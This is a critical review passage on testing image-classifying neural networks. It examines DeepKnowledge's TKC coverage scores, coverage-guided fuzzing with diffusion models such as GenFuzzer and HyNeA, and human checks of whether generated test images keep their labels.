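| IDC, 6 neurons | 3.12 | 3.12 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| KMNC | 48.90 | 56.26 | 60.26 | 62.71 |
| NBC | 4.76 | 11.90 | 14.28 | 15.47 |

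Missaoui and colleagues take TKC's steady rise as evidence that it detects diversity, but any count of distinct items covered can only rise or stay level as a test set grows. Counting the different shades of grey in the corner pixel of each image would produce the same pattern and be useless for finding faults. It would be better to compare test sets of equal size that expose different numbers or kinds of error.

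IDC's flat line is not necessarily a defect either, because the first 2,500 digits may already exercise everything that four neurons can distinguish. TKC's extra combinations are an improvement only if the later images reveal new kinds of errors, and the authors do not examine the errors.

The experiments may also have been unfair to IDC. With six neurons on LeNet-4, Gerasimou and colleagues had reported an IDC of 58.8% for the original MNIST test set. The 2024 figure is 3.12%, or 2 combinations out of 64. The trained networks may differ, but the choice of layer could matter as much, since in 2020 IDC on LeNet-5 was almost three times as high near the output as in the first layer. The 2024 paper says that each criterion was run with its recommended settings, and it lists those settings for every criterion except IDC.

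The paper also reports a "positive correlation" between TKC and the existing criteria, again without a coefficient. Two scores that can only rise or stay level over the same four test sets will almost always correlate positively, so this does not show that they measure the same property. NC and IDC did not change on LeNet4, so their correlation with TKC is undefined there.

### Changing the OOD data

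If TK neurons are the part of a network that carries knowledge over to new data, different reasonable choices of OOD data should select many of the same neurons. The last experiment changed only the OOD dataset, using 800 images each time. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign photographs.

| Network and ID data | OOD data | TK neurons | TKC, 30% of neurons | TKC, all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
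| LeNet1, MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 29 | 30.23% | 38.32% |
| LeNet1, MNIST | EMNIST | 12 | 71.43% | 49.44% |
| LeNet4, MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 24 | 28.89% | 34.30% |
| LeNet4, MNIST | EMNIST | 12 | 66.67% | 50.13% |
| LeNet5, SVHN | EMNIST | 87 | 39.71% | 8.71% |
| LeNet5, SVHN | GTSRB | 75 | 14.01% | 1.37% |

LeNet1's score more than doubled when the authors replaced the OOD dataset of clothes with one of letters and digits, while keeping the network and test set the same. Part of the increase comes from selecting fewer neurons, which have fewer combinations. But on SVHN both the number of neurons and the score fell, which the authors call unexpected. They also report that most of the selected neurons changed with the OOD dataset. This is the paper's most damaging result for the idea of TK neurons, because it suggests that the selection depends heavily on the pair of datasets, and that two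 engineers testing the same network could be measuring largely different parts of it.

They propose restricting the choice to ID and OOD datasets whose images all belong to one broad category. This would help, but their main experiments don't follow the rule, since Fashion-MNIST shows clothes and MNIST shows digits. EMNIST fits the rule better, but it also contains handwritten digits, which are hardly OOD for a network trained on MNIST. The rule also doesn't specify how broad a category may be, and the paper gives no measure of similarity that an engineer could use to reject a poor choice.

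The scores for LeNet1 and LeNet4 with Fashion-MNIST are also anomalous because they rise when the authors use all the TK neurons instead of 30% of them. Under the formula, adding a neuron with three clusters triples the total number of combinations but can at most triple the number reached, so TKC cannot rise. LeNet1 also scores 30.23% with 30% of the neurons, but it scored 0.35% in the earlier experiment with the same network, datasets and percentage. In that experiment, 10% of the candidates was 17 neurons, so 30% would be about 51, whereas here 30% of 29 is only about 9. The size of the OOD sample may explain the difference, in which case engineers would also have to report that size.

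Missaoui and colleagues say that errors in the networks and datasets, and bias in computing TKC, could threaten the validity of their results. They address the first threat by choosing widely used datasets and architectures, and the second by running a range of experiments. They accept that DeepKnowledge needs further tests in which a network learns from labelled examples in the new domain, which could show whether TK neurons transfer knowledge under harder shifts. They do not list the choice of OOD data as a threat, despite the results above.

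### Use and evaluation since 2024

No outside team seems to have published an evaluation of DeepKnowledge by late 2026. Guo and colleagues' survey, which covers work up to April 2025, includes DeepImportance in its table of criteria but not DeepKnowledge. They required preprints to have at least ten citations, so they may have left DeepKnowledge out because it had too few. *ADEPT* (2026), a software framework that runs many adequacy measures through one interface, supports NC and its variants, surprise adequacy and several newer measures, but not TKC. The "IDC" it lists is input distribution coverage, an unrelated measure.

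The method has had one practical trial, in a European project on search-and-rescue drones. *Multi-Partner Project* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025), which Missaoui and Gerasimou co-wrote, describes how the project used DeepKnowledge with tiny YOLOv4, a compact network for detecting people in camera images. Besides scoring the network before deployment, DeepKnowledge analysed its activations during flight and estimated how uncertain each detection was, which is a different task from judging a test set.

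The drones combined this estimate with two other tools. SafeML compares incoming images with the training data, and SINADRA estimates the risk of missing a person. When the combined uncertainty exceeded 90% at high altitude, a drone flew lower. Uncertainty then fell to about 75%, and Nikolaou and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 99.8%. They give no accuracy for the higher altitude and no result for DeepKnowledge alone. People look larger from a lower altitude, so a drone that descended on a fixed schedule might have detected them just as well.

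## How does GenFuzzer make test images, and does higher coverage mean better tests?

GenFuzzer makes new test images and uses coverage to decide which to keep, whereas DeepImportance and DeepKnowledge only score an existing test set.

Collecting and labelling images is expensive, so engineers often enlarge a dataset by data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the images they already have. The usual alterations, such as flipping, resizing and adding noise, affect only geometry or colour. A flipped photograph of a lorry on a motorway still shows the same scene. Missaoui and Gerasimou argue that test sets made this way have limited diversity, and that testers learn little from the results about a network's robustness. They instead use semantic augmentation, which changes what the image shows, for example by making the lorry drive through snow.

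### How coverage-guided fuzzing works

Fuzzing comes from ordinary software testing, where a tool feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the inputs that run new parts of the code and alters them again. For a neural network, a criterion such as neuron coverage (NC) replaces code coverage. A typical fuzzer repeats five steps:

1. It picks a labelled image from a pool of seeds, which at first come from an existing dataset.
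2. It alters the image.
3. It checks that the result is still a valid test, for instance by limiting how far the pixels may change, and discards the image if not.
4. It runs the network on the image. If the answer differs from the seed's label, it reports a possible failure.
5. It recalculates coverage. If the score has risen, the image joins the test set and the pool of seeds. Otherwise the fuzzer discards it.

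Suppose the tests so far have activated 70 of a network's 100 neurons. An altered image that activates two more raises neuron coverage (NC) to 72%, so the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. If another image activates only neurons among the first 70, the fuzzer does not alter it further, even if the network misclassifies it.

A generative model allows much larger changes in the second step, but makes the third step harder. A little noise cannot turn a lorry into a bus, so a limit on pixel changes usually keeps the label correct. But a generative model can redraw half the picture, so counting changed pixels no longer shows whether the lorry is still there.

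*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes GenFuzzer as using diffusion models with targeted inpainting. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To make a new image, it starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps, often guided by a written prompt. Inpainting redraws one region of an existing image this way and leaves the rest unchanged, so a tester could, in principle, replace the road in a picture of a lorry and keep the lorry.

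### What the 26% increase measures

Missaoui and Gerasimou report that GenFuzzer increased "widely-used coverage criteria" by up to 26% on common image classification datasets and networks. They do not name the datasets, networks, criteria or baseline for the increase in the abstract, so we cannot tell from it whether the criteria included Importance-Driven Coverage (IDC). If they did, GenFuzzer directly continues DeepImportance by using the IDC score to guide test generation. If not, the two share only the general idea that activations can guide testing.

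The size of the increase is also ambiguous. If the starting value were 50%, a relative increase of 26% would give 63%, while an increase of 26 percentage points would give 76%. "Up to" means this was the best result, so the typical one could be much smaller.

A rise in coverage is also weak evidence in favor of a coverage-guided fuzzer, because the fuzzer keeps only the images that raise coverage. The same loop would raise coverage even with flips and noise, unless coverage had already reached its limit. The increase would support semantic augmentation if it were measured against a fuzzer that used the same seeds, criterion and number of images but made only simple alterations. Even then, it would show only that the images produce more varied activations. Whether they also reveal more faults depends on how closely coverage and faults are related.

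### Does raising coverage find more faults?

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher neuron coverage (NC) means better tests in their 2020 study, *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified adversarial attacks to also increase NC. Test sets with higher NC detected fewer defects, contained less natural images and produced predictions that favoured particular classes. This is direct evidence against using NC as a goal for generating tests, which is a stronger objection than imprecision.

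Later researchers have largely accepted this. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (Attaoui and Pastore, 2025) states that several studies, including the one from 2020, found neuron activation analysis of limited use for finding failures or retraining networks. However, one of its examples of such analysis is a 2024 criterion based on neuron importance, which the 2020 study could not have tested. The evidence against NC does not automatically apply to criteria that select neurons more carefully, such as IDC.

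In *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing*, Huang, Sun and colleagues point out that some coverage criteria reach 100% after only a few inputs, which leaves a fuzzer with nothing to guide it. They propose guiding the fuzzer by what neurons represent, and report better results than with 12 coverage criteria. This supports the use of neurons in testing, but also suggests that the older criteria were poor guides.

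Attaoui and Pastore's own experiment also provides some support for using activations. They generated images of Mars to test a network that labels each pixel as sand, bedrock or another type of ground. One version of their search looked for images with high surprise, meaning activations unlike those from training. Another looked for images on which the network's answer changed when the image was flipped. They then retrained the network on the images from each search and measured how well its predicted regions overlapped with the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with surprise and to 0.51 with flipping. The two searches produced similarly diverse images.

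Activations can therefore be a useful guide, though here they did no better than a simple flip. The surprise search scored each image separately and did not measure how much of the network the whole set covered, so its success is not evidence that higher coverage means better tests. The result also complicates GenFuzzer's case against simple alterations, because comparing the network's outputs before and after a flip can help find difficult images even if the flipped copy adds little variety to the test set.

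### When a generated image loses its label

Suppose a fuzzer alters a photograph of a cat until the network answers "dog". If the picture now shows a dog, the test is invalid because the network answered correctly. Label preservation is the requirement that an altered image still belongs to its recorded class. A search for misclassifications tends to violate it, because changing the subject of a picture is an easy way to change the network's answer. Coverage guidance has a related weakness, since a meaningless image may produce unusual activations and raise the score. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, cite evidence that higher NC can lead to invalid images.

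They measured the problem in their own benchmark for three kinds of generative model. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images into short lists of numbers and reconstruct them. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains an image generator against a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. The third was Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model guided by text. All three turn a list of numbers (a latent vector) into a picture, and a small change to the vector can alter the shape, pose or colour of what the picture shows.

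The benchmark covered five tasks: MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, CIFAR-10 photographs, and the teddy bear and pizza classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Maryam and colleagues made 100 starting images for each model and task, and discarded those that the classifier already got wrong. A genetic algorithm then made 25 variants of each remaining vector, kept the most promising ones, and combined and altered them for up to 250 rounds. It ranked the variants by

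fitness = p(recorded class) − highest p(any other class)

where p is the classifier's score for a class. An image with scores of 0.6 for "pizza" and 0.3 for "plate" has a fitness of 0.3. Below zero, the classifier has changed its answer and the search stops.

The researchers then asked 364 people what the misclassified images showed, with two people judging each image. For the larger of two mutation sizes, the table gives the number of misclassified images that were valid and still showed the recorded class, out of the total.

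| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Altogether, people confirmed only 363 of the 1,104 apparent failures, about a third. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the researchers did not count an image as valid when its two judges disagreed. Some of the starting images from the GAN and the diffusion model may also have been wrong, since only the classifier had checked them.

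Diffusion models did best on the photographs and worst on the digits. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model produced 37 usable failures and the GAN produced 5, a ratio of about seven, although the paper's text gives the advantage as up to 32 times. Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger mutations made the images less valid or less faithful to their labels. But for the diffusion model on SVHN, larger mutations raised apparent failures from 66 to 95 and cut usable ones from 15 to 4, so a tester who counted only misclassifications would have chosen the worse setting.

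These figures do not measure GenFuzzer, which redraws parts of images instead of searching through latent vectors. They do show why people need to check the generated images as well as measure coverage. An image that no longer matches its label can raise coverage as much as a good one, so the 26% increase doesn't show how many of GenFuzzer's images are usable.

Choosing carefully what to change can preserve far more labels. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) first uses a captioning model to describe an image. A language model then picks details, such as the weather, that can change without affecting the correct answer, and rewrites the caption. Finally, a diffusion model draws the new scene while following the outlines of the original. Human judges found that over 99.7% of the altered ImageNet images kept their labels.

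This rate is not directly comparable with the benchmark's, because DILLEMA does not search for misclassifications and the judges did not look only at failures. The method also depends on the language model correctly identifying which details matter to the label. One example in the paper turns a yellow bird blue, which is harmless if the class is "bird". But ImageNet has separate classes for goldfinches and indigo buntings, which colour helps distinguish, so such a change could make the label wrong, and an ordinary judge might not notice.

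### Steering the generator towards a failure

Weissl and colleagues have a different objection to GenFuzzer, which they group with methods that alter prompts or noise. They argue that these methods give testers limited control over the result. A prompt such as "a lorry in fog" describes a scene but doesn't specify which foggy lorry will confuse the network. They also object that inpainting methods use a second model to restrict changes to suitable regions, though that restriction may help preserve the label.

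Their method, HyNeA, uses the network's own errors to steer the generator. It keeps a diffusion model's weights fixed and attaches a trainable copy of some of its layers. The connections from the copy start at zero, so at first it has no effect. The model draws an image X₀, such as a pizza, and HyNeA checks that the classifier recognises it. HyNeA then aims for a particular wrong answer t by reducing

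L = ‖X − X₀‖ − log p(t)

The first term is the pixel distance between the current image X and the original. The second is large when the classifier gives t a low probability. With natural logarithms, it is 4.6 at a probability of 1% and 0.1 at 90%. HyNeA backpropagates L through the classifier and all the denoising steps, adjusts the copied layers slightly, and generates the image again. It repeats this until the classifier misclassifies the image.

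Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with Mimicry, which blends the latent vectors of a GAN, and GIFTbench, the diffusion-based search from Maryam and colleagues' benchmark. The comparison used ten ImageNet classes and three classifiers, and did not include GenFuzzer.

| Method | Images misclassified | Label preserved, according to people | Realism, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 100% | 78.7% | 0.75 |
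| Mimicry | 82–95% | 28.7% | 0.39 |
| GIFTbench | 100% | 46.3% | 0.44 |

HyNeA ran the classifier about 25 times or fewer per test image on average, while Mimicry ran it about 2,500 times. The reduction in time was much smaller, because each HyNeA step takes a lot of computation. On one classifier, an image took 94 seconds with HyNeA and 109 with Mimicry.

The human ratings come from only 20 valid survey responses, and the judges agreed only moderately. They saw 20 images each from HyNeA and Mimicry but just four from GIFTbench, so the comparison with GIFTbench is especially uncertain. Even with HyNeA, the judges did not confirm the label in about a fifth of their judgements, so its 100% failure rate overstates the number of real faults. HyNeA also requires access to the classifier's weights, which an outside tester may not have.

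HyNeA and the benchmark's search are both guided by the classifier's output instead of neuron coverage. The output is more closely related to errors, but a search for errors can find the same weakness repeatedly, so a good coverage measure could still help by spreading the tests out. Neither study compared its search with a coverage-guided one.

### Covering conditions instead of neurons

Another option is to measure coverage of the conditions in which a network will be used. Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, look for conditions that are rare in a test set, such as night, and use a diffusion model to turn daytime pictures into night scenes. They trained the generator on real day and night pictures because they found hand-written prompts unreliable for making test images. This finding supports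 Weissl and colleagues' concern about control.

They also used a more informative measure of success than a rise in coverage. They trained two networks to detect whether a trail camera picture contained an animal, one on daytime pictures and the other on both daytime and night-time pictures, then checked which one scored higher on each test set. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine missed animals and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1.

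| Test set | Trained on day only | Trained on day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Original, mostly day | 0.705 | 0.694 |
| With generated night pictures | 0.591 | 0.642 |
| With more real night pictures | 0.603 | 0.645 |

The network that had never seen night pictures scored higher on the original test set. Adding generated pictures reversed the ranking and gave scores close to those obtained with real pictures. An experiment on driving images also reversed the ranking, though by a smaller margin. These results are good evidence for GenFuzzer's central idea that semantic augmentation can improve a test set, but they don't support using neuron coverage to guide it.

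The method needs real night pictures to train the generator, which limits its use in practice. Hashemi and colleagues took theirs from the training portions of the datasets, although they designed the method for testers who cannot see a network's training data. Their statistical checks on the generated images were also an imperfect guide to the test results. With a generator trained on the wrong dataset, the checks gave poor scores, but the test results for driving barely changed.
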